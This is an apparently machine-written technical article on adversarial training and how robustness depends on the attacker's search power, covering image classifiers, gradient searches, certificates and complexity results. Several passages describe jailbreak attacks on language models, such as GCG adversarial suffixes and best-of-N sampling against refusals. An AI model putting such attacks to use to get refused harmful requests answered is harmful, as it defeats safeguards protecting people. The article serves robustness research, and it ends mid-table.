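# Adversarial Training and the Attacker's Search Power

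## Adversarial training and the search inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Developers search for such inputs, train the model to handle the ones they find, and then search again, because the changed model fails on different inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the early 2010s and have since applied it to language models. It is still widely used, and *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) lists it among the most effective defences for deep-learning models.

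Adversarial training depends on a search for inputs that make the model fail. The model may also fail on inputs that no practical search reaches, and training has no direct effect on those. The main question about adversarial training is therefore how far robustness extends beyond the searches that produced it. Answering it requires specifying what an attacker may do and what the search computes.

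### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier change its answer. They found such changes for every image they tried, on several networks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

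Ordinary testing is a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it deliberately may find it quickly.

Any claim about robustness needs a threat model, which specifies which inputs an attacker may submit and what the attacker knows about the model. Without one, the claim is meaningless, because an attacker allowed to replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog can always change the answer. Two threat models are common in the literature.

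For images, the usual rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The allowed inputs form a box around the original image, with one dimension per pixel, and researchers assume that nothing inside the box changes what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues concede that this rule is a poor match for real attackers, who have no reason to respect a per-pixel limit. But the rule is precise, and a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

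Under a common rule for attacks on language models, the attacker can't change the original prompt but can add a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mostly used strings of ten tokens. Even at that length, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different strings.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know the whole system, black-box attackers can do little more than submit inputs and read outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Researchers usually test against white-box attackers, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less.

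Neither part of the threat model limits how long the attacker may search. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats computational effort as a component of an attacker's capability, separate from knowledge and the constraints on the input. This separation matters here because the formal objective of adversarial training has no term for effort.

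### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make its average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for input x gets further from the correct answer y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average. With S for the set of allowed changes, the problem becomes:

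minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss at the most damaging input the threat model allows. E averages this loss over examples (x, y) from the data, which gives the worst-case risk. The outer minimisation is the search for parameters that make this risk small. If a developer could reduce it to nearly zero, hardly any example would have an allowed change that makes the model fail, so even a clever and patient attacker would rarely find one.

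The inner maximum is hard to find. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks across the box, and no formula gives the highest one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proved that finding the highest peak is NP-hard for networks built from the most common kind of unit, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. In practice, developers replace the maximum with a search and train on whatever the search returns.

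Howe and colleagues ran the resulting loop in rounds. In each round they attacked the current version of the model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn partly from the pool and partly from clean data. Mądry and colleagues instead ran a new search at every training step and trained only on the results. In both methods, the search takes up most of the computation. According to *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), the search accounts for all the extra computation that adversarial training requires over ordinary training, since a forty-step search adds forty gradient computations for each example every time training visits it.

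Danskin's theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect the substitution to work. It implies that a parameter change that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. But the theorem assumes that the search has found the true maximum and that the loss is smooth, which is not the case for most networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments in which the loss on their adversarial examples fell steadily during training, though the same search had supplied those examples.

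### Three ways to search

The simplest search takes a single step. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. A positive slope means that brightening the pixel raises the loss. The search keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

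Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this step to make adversarial training practical. They argued that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so one slope per pixel gives an attacker most of the information needed. With ε = 0.25 on pixels running from 0 to 1, the step made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. After training on examples from the same search, regenerated as the model changed, the error rate was 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the gain came from the search.

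Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point in the box, computes the gradient, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has left the box to the nearest edge. It then repeats the process from the new point. Because a run can end at a local maximum where the loss is still fairly low, a thorough attacker restarts from other random points and keeps the input with the highest loss.

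Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 40 such steps per example and ε = 0.3, then measured its accuracy under searches of increasing effort.

| Search used in the test | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| One gradient-sign step | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
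| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An attack that searched with fifty times the effort used in training lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. The decline was slow but had not stopped at the largest search tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a model trained against a 7-step search scored 50.0% against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

The main evidence for trusting PGD comes from a different experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist where gradient-based searches would not find them, and their experiment could not have ruled these out.

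Text needs a different kind of search, because a token can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another token. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) still uses gradients, on a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them by topic. The classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. The gradient has a slope for every entry in that list, including the entries for absent characters, so the slope for the new character minus the slope for the old one estimates how a swap would change the loss. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible swap, while trying them all would take a separate pass for each.

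The gradient gives only a linear estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another, and this estimate can be badly off. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the token search that Howe and colleagues used, therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a set of promising single-token changes. It then queries the model to find the best of these and starts the next round from there. Each round requires more gradient computations and queries, so this search also has a compute budget that an attacker can raise.

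The success of such a search is usually measured by the attack success rate. For a classifier, Howe and colleagues define this as the share of examples that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They exclude examples the model already gets wrong so that low accuracy isn't mistaken for weak robustness. For models that generate free text, they count only the harmful requests that the model refused before the attack, and use a second language model to judge whether the original model answered them afterwards.

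Ebrahimi and colleagues provide an early example of training against a weaker attack than the one used in testing. Their best search made one character change at a time, recomputed the gradient after each, and tracked several candidate texts. This was too slow for training, so they instead computed one gradient and made all the highest-ranked changes at once. Training with this faster search cut the success rate of the full search from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attributed the high remaining rate mainly to the test attack being stronger. Training on randomly chosen character changes reduced the rate only to 95.63%.

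### Two examples worked by hand

Small examples show when a gradient search finds the true maximum. One example is a classifier with two inputs, a and b, and the score 2a − b, which is correct whenever the score is positive. At the point (1, 1), the score is 1. An attacker may change each input by at most e.

Lowering a by e reduces the score by 2e, and raising b by e reduces it by another e. No other allowed change lowers the score more, so the worst score is 1 − 3e. At e = 0.2 the worst score is 0.4, so the point is still classified correctly. At e = 0.4 the worst input is (0.6, 1.4), where the score is −0.2 and the point is misclassified. The gradient-sign step reaches this input directly, because a linear score has the same slopes everywhere and their signs point to the worst corner of the box.

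The same arithmetic explains why image classifiers are so vulnerable. An attack can shift a linear model's output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of inputs even when each weight is small. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier that distinguishes threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

In another example, a single input x has the score 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.3), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 0 the score is 1, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.5 in either direction. The score is flat below 0.3, so the gradient at 0 is zero and the one-step search doesn't move, which leaves 1 as the worst score it finds. But at x = 0.5, which the attacker is allowed to reach, the score is 1 − 10·0.2 = −1, which is a failure.

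Random restarts help, but more steps from the same starting point do not, because every step has length zero. The slope begins at 0.3, and a search that starts beyond it, in the fifth of the allowed range from 0.3 to 0.5, reaches the failure. Twenty random starts miss it only about 1% of the time. If the model instead has ten inputs and the score starts to fall only when all of them exceed 0.3, the chance for each start drops to 0.2^10, about one in ten million, and twenty starts will almost certainly miss the failure.

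### Training on found examples minimises a lower bound

The loss at any input a search returns cannot exceed the loss at the worst allowed input, so the average loss a developer measures with a search is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary test error, where overestimates and underestimates average out. A developer cannot tell from the search estimate alone how far it falls below the true risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed an adversarial input. For attacks on text, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting every failed attack together with the search procedure used.

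In testing, a loose lower bound on the worst-case loss makes a model look more robust than it is. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* that the consequences are worse in training. Training minimises the measured loss, which falls furthest below the true worst-case loss where the search performs badly. The optimiser can therefore reduce the measured loss by moving towards models on which the search fails, which is called gradient masking when misleading gradients are the cause. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed minimising an upper bound instead, which also yields a certificate, a proof that no allowed input can raise the loss above the bound.

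The effect appears when we compare the flat example above, which has score 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.3), with a linear model that has score 1 − x, again at x = 0 with changes of up to 0.5. The linear model's true worst score is 0.5, so it never fails, and the one-step search finds that value exactly. The flat model's true worst score is −1, but the search returns 1. A developer who trains against the one-step search will see a lower loss on the flat model and keep it, although an attacker can make only that model fail.

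## Robustness relative to an attacker: definition and argument

An attack success rate measures how often one attack, run with one search budget, succeeds against one model. A claim about robustness has to cover other attackers too, and its meaning depends on which ones. A model has search-relative robustness if it rarely fails against a stated class of attacks with a stated search budget.

### Risk as a function of the search budget

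Take a model f, a threat model and a class of attacks, for example all attacks that use only gradients. Write s(A, f) for the success rate of attack A on f. This is the probability, over examples that f handles correctly and over A's own random choices, that A returns an allowed input on which f fails. The search-relative risk at budget B is the highest success rate that any attack in the class can reach without spending more than B:

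R(B) = sup of s(A, f) over all attacks A in the class that cost at most B

The supremum, sup, is the maximum success rate where one exists and otherwise the value that the success rates approach. R(B) never falls as B grows, because every attack that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. It also cannot exceed the worst-case risk R*, defined here as the share of examples with at least one allowed input that makes the model fail, because an attack can succeed only on those examples.

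An evaluator can't try every attack in a class, so in practice they run a few and report the best result. This gives a chain of inequalities:

measured success rate ≤ R(B) ≤ R*

Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the measured risk and the true risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. The chain splits this gap into failures that a better attack would have found within the same budget and failures that no attack in the class can find within that budget.

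Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define risk in this way through a game. A challenger trains a model on random examples, draws a fresh example and hands it to an attacker, who may query the model. The attacker wins by returning an input within b changes of the original that the model gets wrong. The risk is the highest probability of winning among a class of attackers, such as those that a circuit of size s can carry out. (Unlike the attack success rate, it also counts examples that the model gets wrong unaided.)

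In this game, the attacker's circuit is fixed before the challenger draws the training data, so it can't contain a failing input found in advance for this particular model. But someone attacking a deployed model might spend a year finding a string that defeats it on most prompts, then use a single query for each attack. If B counted only that query, the model would look far weaker than it did a year earlier, so B has to include preparation.

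### Work factor

The work factor is the least effort an attacker needs to reach a stated success rate τ. It is the smallest budget B at which the risk R(B) is at least τ, or infinity if no budget reaches τ. The term comes from classical computer security, and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, measuring effort in floating-point operations. A curve of risk against attacker compute shows both the risk at a given budget and the work factor for a given success rate.

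*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst et al., 1993) proposed a curve of this kind for computer systems in general. Reliability engineers describe a machine by the probability that it runs for longer than time t without failing. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with the effort E that an attacker spends before the next breach, and described a system by P(E > e), the probability that it withstands effort e. Time would be the wrong variable because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They wanted effort to include money, skill and anything the attacker learns offline or by practising on another system, which makes it broader than compute and much harder to measure.

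### A worked example: random search

Suppose one random query in a million makes a model fail, and an attacker submits B independent random queries. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^B.

| Queries | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The work factor for a 50% success rate is therefore about 693,000 queries. Two evaluators could run the same attack on the same model with different query budgets and correctly report success rates of 1% and 99.995%. The worst-case risk is 100% in both cases because failing queries exist, and an attacker who already knows one needs only a single query.

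Real curves rarely have this simple shape, because some requests are much easier to break than others. Suppose that half of the harmful requests in a set have a hit rate of one in a thousand and the other half one in a billion. A search of 10,000 queries per request breaks nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the rest, so the success rate is about 50%. With 10 million queries per request, it is about 50.5%. An evaluator who saw so little change over a thousandfold increase in budget might conclude that the attack had reached its limit, but a billion queries per request would raise the rate to about 82%.

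In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this spread of hit rates with a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. They prove that the share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α is smaller when more requests have hit rates close to zero. If α = 0.4, each halving of the unbroken share takes 5.7 times as many tries. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline method.

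They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one after 15. A ranking of attacks, or of models, therefore needs a stated budget. Their extrapolation estimates s(A, f) for a single attack at a larger budget, so R(B) may be higher if a better attack exists.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. It also suggests that some of the extra successes from large attack budgets may be incoherent answers that the automatic judge wrongly accepts. This is a serious concern because small error rates add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless answer in a thousand, 1,000 tries at a request that the model always refuses will still produce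 at least one false success 63% of the time.

### Average-case reliability and the 3/n bound

Average-case reliability is a low failure rate on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, such as ordinary users' queries. If the true failure rate is p, n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) and falls below 5% once np exceeds about 3. Zero failures in n trials therefore support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for medical trials with more than 30 participants, but adds that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless.

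If 10,000 random queries to the model above produce no failures, they support a failure rate below 0.03%. The actual rate is 300 times lower, so this bound is correct, but a low failure rate on random queries does not protect against an attacker who searches deliberately.

The bound no longer holds because it assumes that the tested inputs and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. An attacker picks inputs because they are likely to cause failures, and uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. Littlewood and colleagues made the same point about computer systems in general. They argued that attackers give up on methods that have stopped working and invent others that nobody had imagined during testing, so security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability estimates depend on.

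A narrower version of the bound still holds if each trial is a complete run of the attack. If an evaluator runs one fixed attack at a fixed budget on 300 independently drawn examples and it never succeeds, its success rate on examples from the same distribution is probably below 1%. This bound does not apply to a different attack, or to the same attack with more queries.

Some methods estimate very rare failures but are still average-case methods. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a test set to the billions of queries that a deployed model may receive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that the riskiest of n future queries will exceed a threshold. Its method was fitted on 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests and made reliable predictions about the rest, which stood in for deployment.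 Both papers estimate the worst of many draws from a known source, and their forecasts depend on later queries resembling earlier ones. That is reasonable to expect of ordinary users, but not of attackers.

### Threat models, certificates and cryptography

The threat model determines which failures count, and the budget affects how many of them an attacker finds. For the linear classifier with score 2a − b, R(B) is zero at every budget when the attacker may change each input by at most 0.2. Raising that limit to 0.4 changes the threat model and creates a failing input. When Mądry and colleagues raised their attack on the MNIST classifier from 40 gradient steps to 2,000, they improved the search but kept the same set of allowed inputs.

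Garg and colleagues set separate limits on the size of the change, b, and the attacker's computation, s. Researchers should also vary these limits separately in experiments. If an attack succeeds after being allowed both a longer added string and more iterations, nobody can tell from that result whether the model was vulnerable to a stronger search.

A certificate puts an upper limit on R*, and therefore on the whole curve, however long an attacker searches. But it applies only to the threat model it covers. Garg and colleagues noted in 2019 that changes larger than the certified ones could still fool classifiers while the image looked the same to a person.

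Cryptography resembles search-relative robustness more closely, because it also relies on limits to the attacker's computation. When a short key encrypts a much longer message, an attacker with unlimited computing power can always break the encryption. Cryptographers therefore accept a worst-case risk of 100% and aim for a negligible risk at every amount of computation an attacker could realistically use. They support this with a proof that anyone who broke the scheme efficiently could also solve a specific mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard. If the problem is in fact hard, the claim covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

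Mądry and colleagues likened their "first-order" attacker, who uses only gradients, to the attacker in cryptography, who is limited to polynomial time. But they supported their claim that PGD is the strongest first-order attack only with experiments, and did not prove that a better search would solve a hard problem. Garg and colleagues proved a result of the cryptographic kind for a classification task they built for the purpose, but left open whether anything similar is possible for a practical task such as recognising images.

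### The argument in numbered premises

The case for treating adversarial training as evidence only about comparable attackers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Adversarial training removes failures that its search finds.
2. No affordable search finds all of a model's failures.
3. Removing the failures that a search finds need not remove those beyond its reach.
4. Therefore, success in adversarial training supports claims only about attackers whose search power is comparable to that of the training attack.

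Premise 1 is true only to a degree. Training on a failure usually corrects that failure, but the model must also resist the same attack on new examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, pointed out that no theorem guaranteed this resistance for standard adversarial training, and that deep networks often lacked it in practice. They gave a different training procedure that guarantees it by keeping a model only after it has survived enough attacks in a row. The guarantee assumes that some model in the class withstands the attack completely.

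Premise 2 rests on the general hardness of finding a network's worst input, though particular models, such as linear classifiers, can be exceptions.

Premise 3 is deliberately weak. It is only the claim that training on the failures an attack has found is not guaranteed to fix enough of the others. A filter that blocks exactly the strings the attack found would remove every known failure and leave all the unknown ones. Neural networks generalise better than this filter, because training on one input also changes a model's behaviour on similar inputs, but how far the improvement spreads has to be found by experiment.

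The word "comparable" in the conclusion is also vague. It covers the attacker's budget, algorithm and knowledge of the model, and a large difference in one may matter less than a small difference in another.

### Three readings of the conclusion

People who accept this argument can still mean quite different things by it.

On this reading, the premises establish only that adversarial training does not guarantee robustness against attackers stronger than the training attack. Montasser and colleagues state formally that their procedure secures a model against the specific attacker used in training, but that a stronger attacker may have a much higher success rate. One model that withstands its training attack but fails against a stronger one is enough to show that no general guarantee exists. A guarantee for some class of models would require a theorem that derives robustness against strong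 attacks from robustness against weak ones. Montasser and colleagues left open when that is possible, even for a limited family such as attacks that use only gradients.

**Expected failure** is the stronger, empirical claim that a better attacker will usually succeed. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that hold the model and the threat model fixed, give the attacker more compute or a different algorithm, and measure how much the success rate rises.

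Early results were mixed. Uesato and colleagues attacked five defences for image classifiers with searches that the original evaluations had not used. Accuracy fell to 10% or less for four of them, including two that had originally scored 75%. The fifth, a network adversarially trained with PGD, scored 47% against PGD and 51% against a search that estimates gradients by comparing the loss at separate points. The new search succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this "far from conclusive". The new search was weaker than PGD overall on that network, so the experiment tested a different kind of attacker more than a stronger one. Still, the result counts against the view that any change of algorithm will defeat an adversarially trained model.

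**Impossibility.** On the strongest reading, no training method can produce robustness beyond the developer's search power. Breaking more models cannot establish this, because the next method might work. It would take a proof covering every method in some class. A single method with a certificate is enough to refute the unrestricted version, and the training method of Raghunathan and colleagues already yields certificates for some networks and small changes to the input.

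Montasser and colleagues add another route for developers who can keep updating a model after its release. Suppose the developers see every successful attack, learn the correct answer for it and retrain. If some model in the class is fully robust, the total number of successful attacks has a fixed limit, however powerful the attacker. The limit is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the largest number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make. It can be very large, though in general it is at most the number of bits needed to specify a model, which is 32 million for a network with a million 32-bit parameters. The result also relies on an idealised learning algorithm that nobody can run on networks of that size. But it shows that a developer's limited search before release does not by itself rule out a guarantee against stronger attackers.

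## How hard it is to find a network's worst input

The premise that no practical search finds all of a model's failures draws on complexity theory, which studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size. The theorems are strong, but they concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. On small trained networks, researchers have computed the true worst input exactly and compared it with what ordinary attacks find, and the attacks usually came close.

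### Why exact search is hard

Once it is fixed which ReLU units are on (returning a positive value) and which are off (returning zero), the whole network is linear, and standard methods quickly find the worst input that produces that pattern. But the number of patterns can double with every unit. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. An exhaustive search of one of these networks might have to consider 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

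Whether a faster method could work for every network is a question about the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a network fails somewhere in a box is in NP, because a failing input is the proof and checking it takes one run of the network. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

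Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is also NP-complete to decide the narrower question of whether an attacker can change a classifier's answer by shifting each input value by at most ε.

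### A logical formula written as a network

Both proofs translate logical formulas into networks. The formulas consist of clauses with three conditions each, and a clause is true if at least one of its conditions holds. The problem, known as 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true at once. It is NP-complete. A formula with two clauses is enough to show the translation:

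(u or v or w) and (not u or not v or w)

We write 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not u" becomes 1 − u. If s is the sum of the three conditions in a clause, the network computes the value of the clause as

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

When all three conditions are false, s is 0 and c is 0. When at least one is true, 1 − s is zero or negative, the ReLU returns 0, and c is 1. To join m clauses, the network adds up their values and computes

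output = ReLU(sum of c − (m − 1))

This is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an output of 1 counts as a failure. Four of the eight possible inputs give these results:

| u, v, w | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | s = 0, c = 0 | s = 2, c = 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | s = 2, c = 1 | s = 0, c = 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | s = 1, c = 1 | s = 1, c = 1 | 1 (failure) |
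| 1, 1, 1 | s = 3, c = 1 | s = 1, c = 1 | 1 (failure) |

The network fails on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. In this example, six of the eight inputs do, so random guessing would quickly find one. Larger formulas can be far harder. Each clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a random assignment satisfies 420 independently drawn clauses with probability (7/8)^420, or about 4 × 10^−25. A satisfying assignment may still exist, and an attack that always found the failing input quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

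The construction so far assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but an attacker can also submit values in between. If all the inputs are 0.5, every condition is 0.5, every clause has s = 1.5, and the network outputs 1 even when no assignment satisfies the formula. A further device has to rule this out. Marro and Lombardi put a threshold in front of the clauses that turns each input into 0 or 1. It relies on the fact that computers store inputs with limited precision, so that two different values are always at least some distance μ apart. With z = u − 0.5, the expression

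(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)) / μ

is 0 when u is 0.5 or less and 1 when u is larger. The attacker starts from the point where all inputs are 0.5 and may change each by up to 0.5. The network contains an extra check that makes it output 0 at the starting point itself. An attack then exists if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

### Proofs of robustness, robust parameters and rough estimates

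The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has a short, quickly checkable proof. Marro and Lombardi point out that proving a ReLU classifier has no failing input in the box is coNP-complete. A failing input is a short proof that a classifier is vulnerable. But unless NP and coNP are the same class, any certification method will need extremely long proofs for some robust networks, even if the evaluator has unlimited time to look for them.

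Training a robust network is harder still, because the developer has to find parameters for which no attack exists. Problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible reply belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding robust parameters is complete for this level, even when the network has to be robust on only one input. In their proof, the developer sets some of the formula's variables as parameters, and the attacker sets the others as inputs. If the second level is harder than NP, as most researchers believe, even a developer who could run a perfect attack instantly would have no fast general method for finding robust parameters.

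Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. The theorem only weakly supports that explanation, because it restricts which parameters the developer can choose and doesn't require the resulting network to be accurate. Without the restriction the problem would be trivial, because a network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same answer. The difficulty therefore comes partly from the restriction, and developers can choose parameters much more freely in real training. The theorem also covers only defences fixed at training time, and the same paper describes a check on each incoming input that reverses the asymmetry.

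Even a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest failure is hard to compute in general. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate of this distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as the network grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for such an estimate grows roughly as 2^(n^c), for some constant c between 0 and 1.

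This theorem measures a change by adding up the changes to all the pixels, so it doesn't directly cover the usual threat model, which limits each pixel separately. The same paper, by Weng and colleagues, also contains an algorithm that did much better in practice. On small networks, it computed guaranteed lower bounds on the distance to the nearest failure that were within a factor of two or three of the exact value, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method of Katz and colleagues.

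### Ordinary attacks compared with exact answers

Theory and practice can differ because the proofs use networks built specifically for them. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose these networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise naturally. They also measured how far ordinary attacks fall short on trained networks.

One study trained 18 small classifiers, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some in the standard way and some with adversarial training. For more than 2,200 images from each dataset, it ran a pool of seven attacks, including PGD, the one-step gradient search and plain random noise, and kept the nearest failing input that any of them found. An exact solver then computed the true distance to the nearest failure. With the faster attack settings, which took about eight hours on one ordinary machine, the pool overestimated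 this distance by an average of only 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. Slower, more thorough settings made little difference, with average overestimates of 4.09% and 2.21%.

Errors of this size matter only near the limit of the threat model. If an image's nearest failure is at a distance of 0.097 and the attack finds one at 0.101, an evaluator who tests with ε = 0.1 will wrongly count the image as robust. If the nearest failure is at 0.05, the attack will succeed despite an error of this size.

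The comparison leaves out the cases the exact solver could not finish, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. These could be the cases where ordinary attacks do worst. The networks were also poor classifiers by current standards, and the best labelled only 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, for a single gradient-based attack on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The true nearest failure was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack found, but in many cases it was 30% or 40% closer. In the most extreme cases, the gradient had at first led the attack away from the nearest failure. The attack could reach that failure if it first took a small step towards it, but random steps did not help much, so random restarts would have given false reassurance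 in these cases.

### An exact measurement of adversarial training

Carlini and colleagues also used exact search to test whether adversarial training removes failures or only hides them from attacks. They trained a second copy of the network with the method of Mądry and colleagues. For each of the 90 combinations of ten images and nine wrong digits, they looked for the smallest change that would make each network classify the image as that wrong digit.

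The exact solver finished on both networks in 35 cases. In these, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest failure from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can find closer failures in these cases, however much compute it uses. The ordinary attack had measured a similar rise, from 0.042 to 0.18. It overestimated the distance by about the same proportion on both networks, so adversarial training had not made the nearest failures harder for the attack to find.

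This is good evidence that adversarial training can make a network robust to attacks far stronger than the one used in training. But in 7 of the 35 cases the nearest failure moved closer, by 12.8% on average. The sample is also small and not random, since it contains only cases that the solver could finish.

Adversarial training made exact search easier, though it is unclear why. The solver finished 81 of the 90 cases on the adversarially trained network and only 38 on the original. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network made less use of its ReLU units, but they found no significant difference when they checked.

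### What complete verifiers can handle

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds a failing input or proves that the threat model contains none. The leading verifiers first compute outer bounds on the network's outputs over the set of allowed inputs. If the worst values within these bounds are safe, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem, for example into one case where a particular ReLU unit is on and one where it is off, and computes tighter bounds for each. It repeats this until it has settled every case or found a failure. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every unit, which is consistent with the hardness theorems, but good bounds settle many cases early.

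The time needed depends heavily on the size of the box. In 2017 Katz and colleagues tested one of the aircraft networks around a single input. Their verifier took 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed in July 2026 on rented computers of equal cost. Three of them solved all 186 tasks on the aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. When researchers first attempted these tasks, some had taken days and others had never finished. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on networks of different sizes:

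| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
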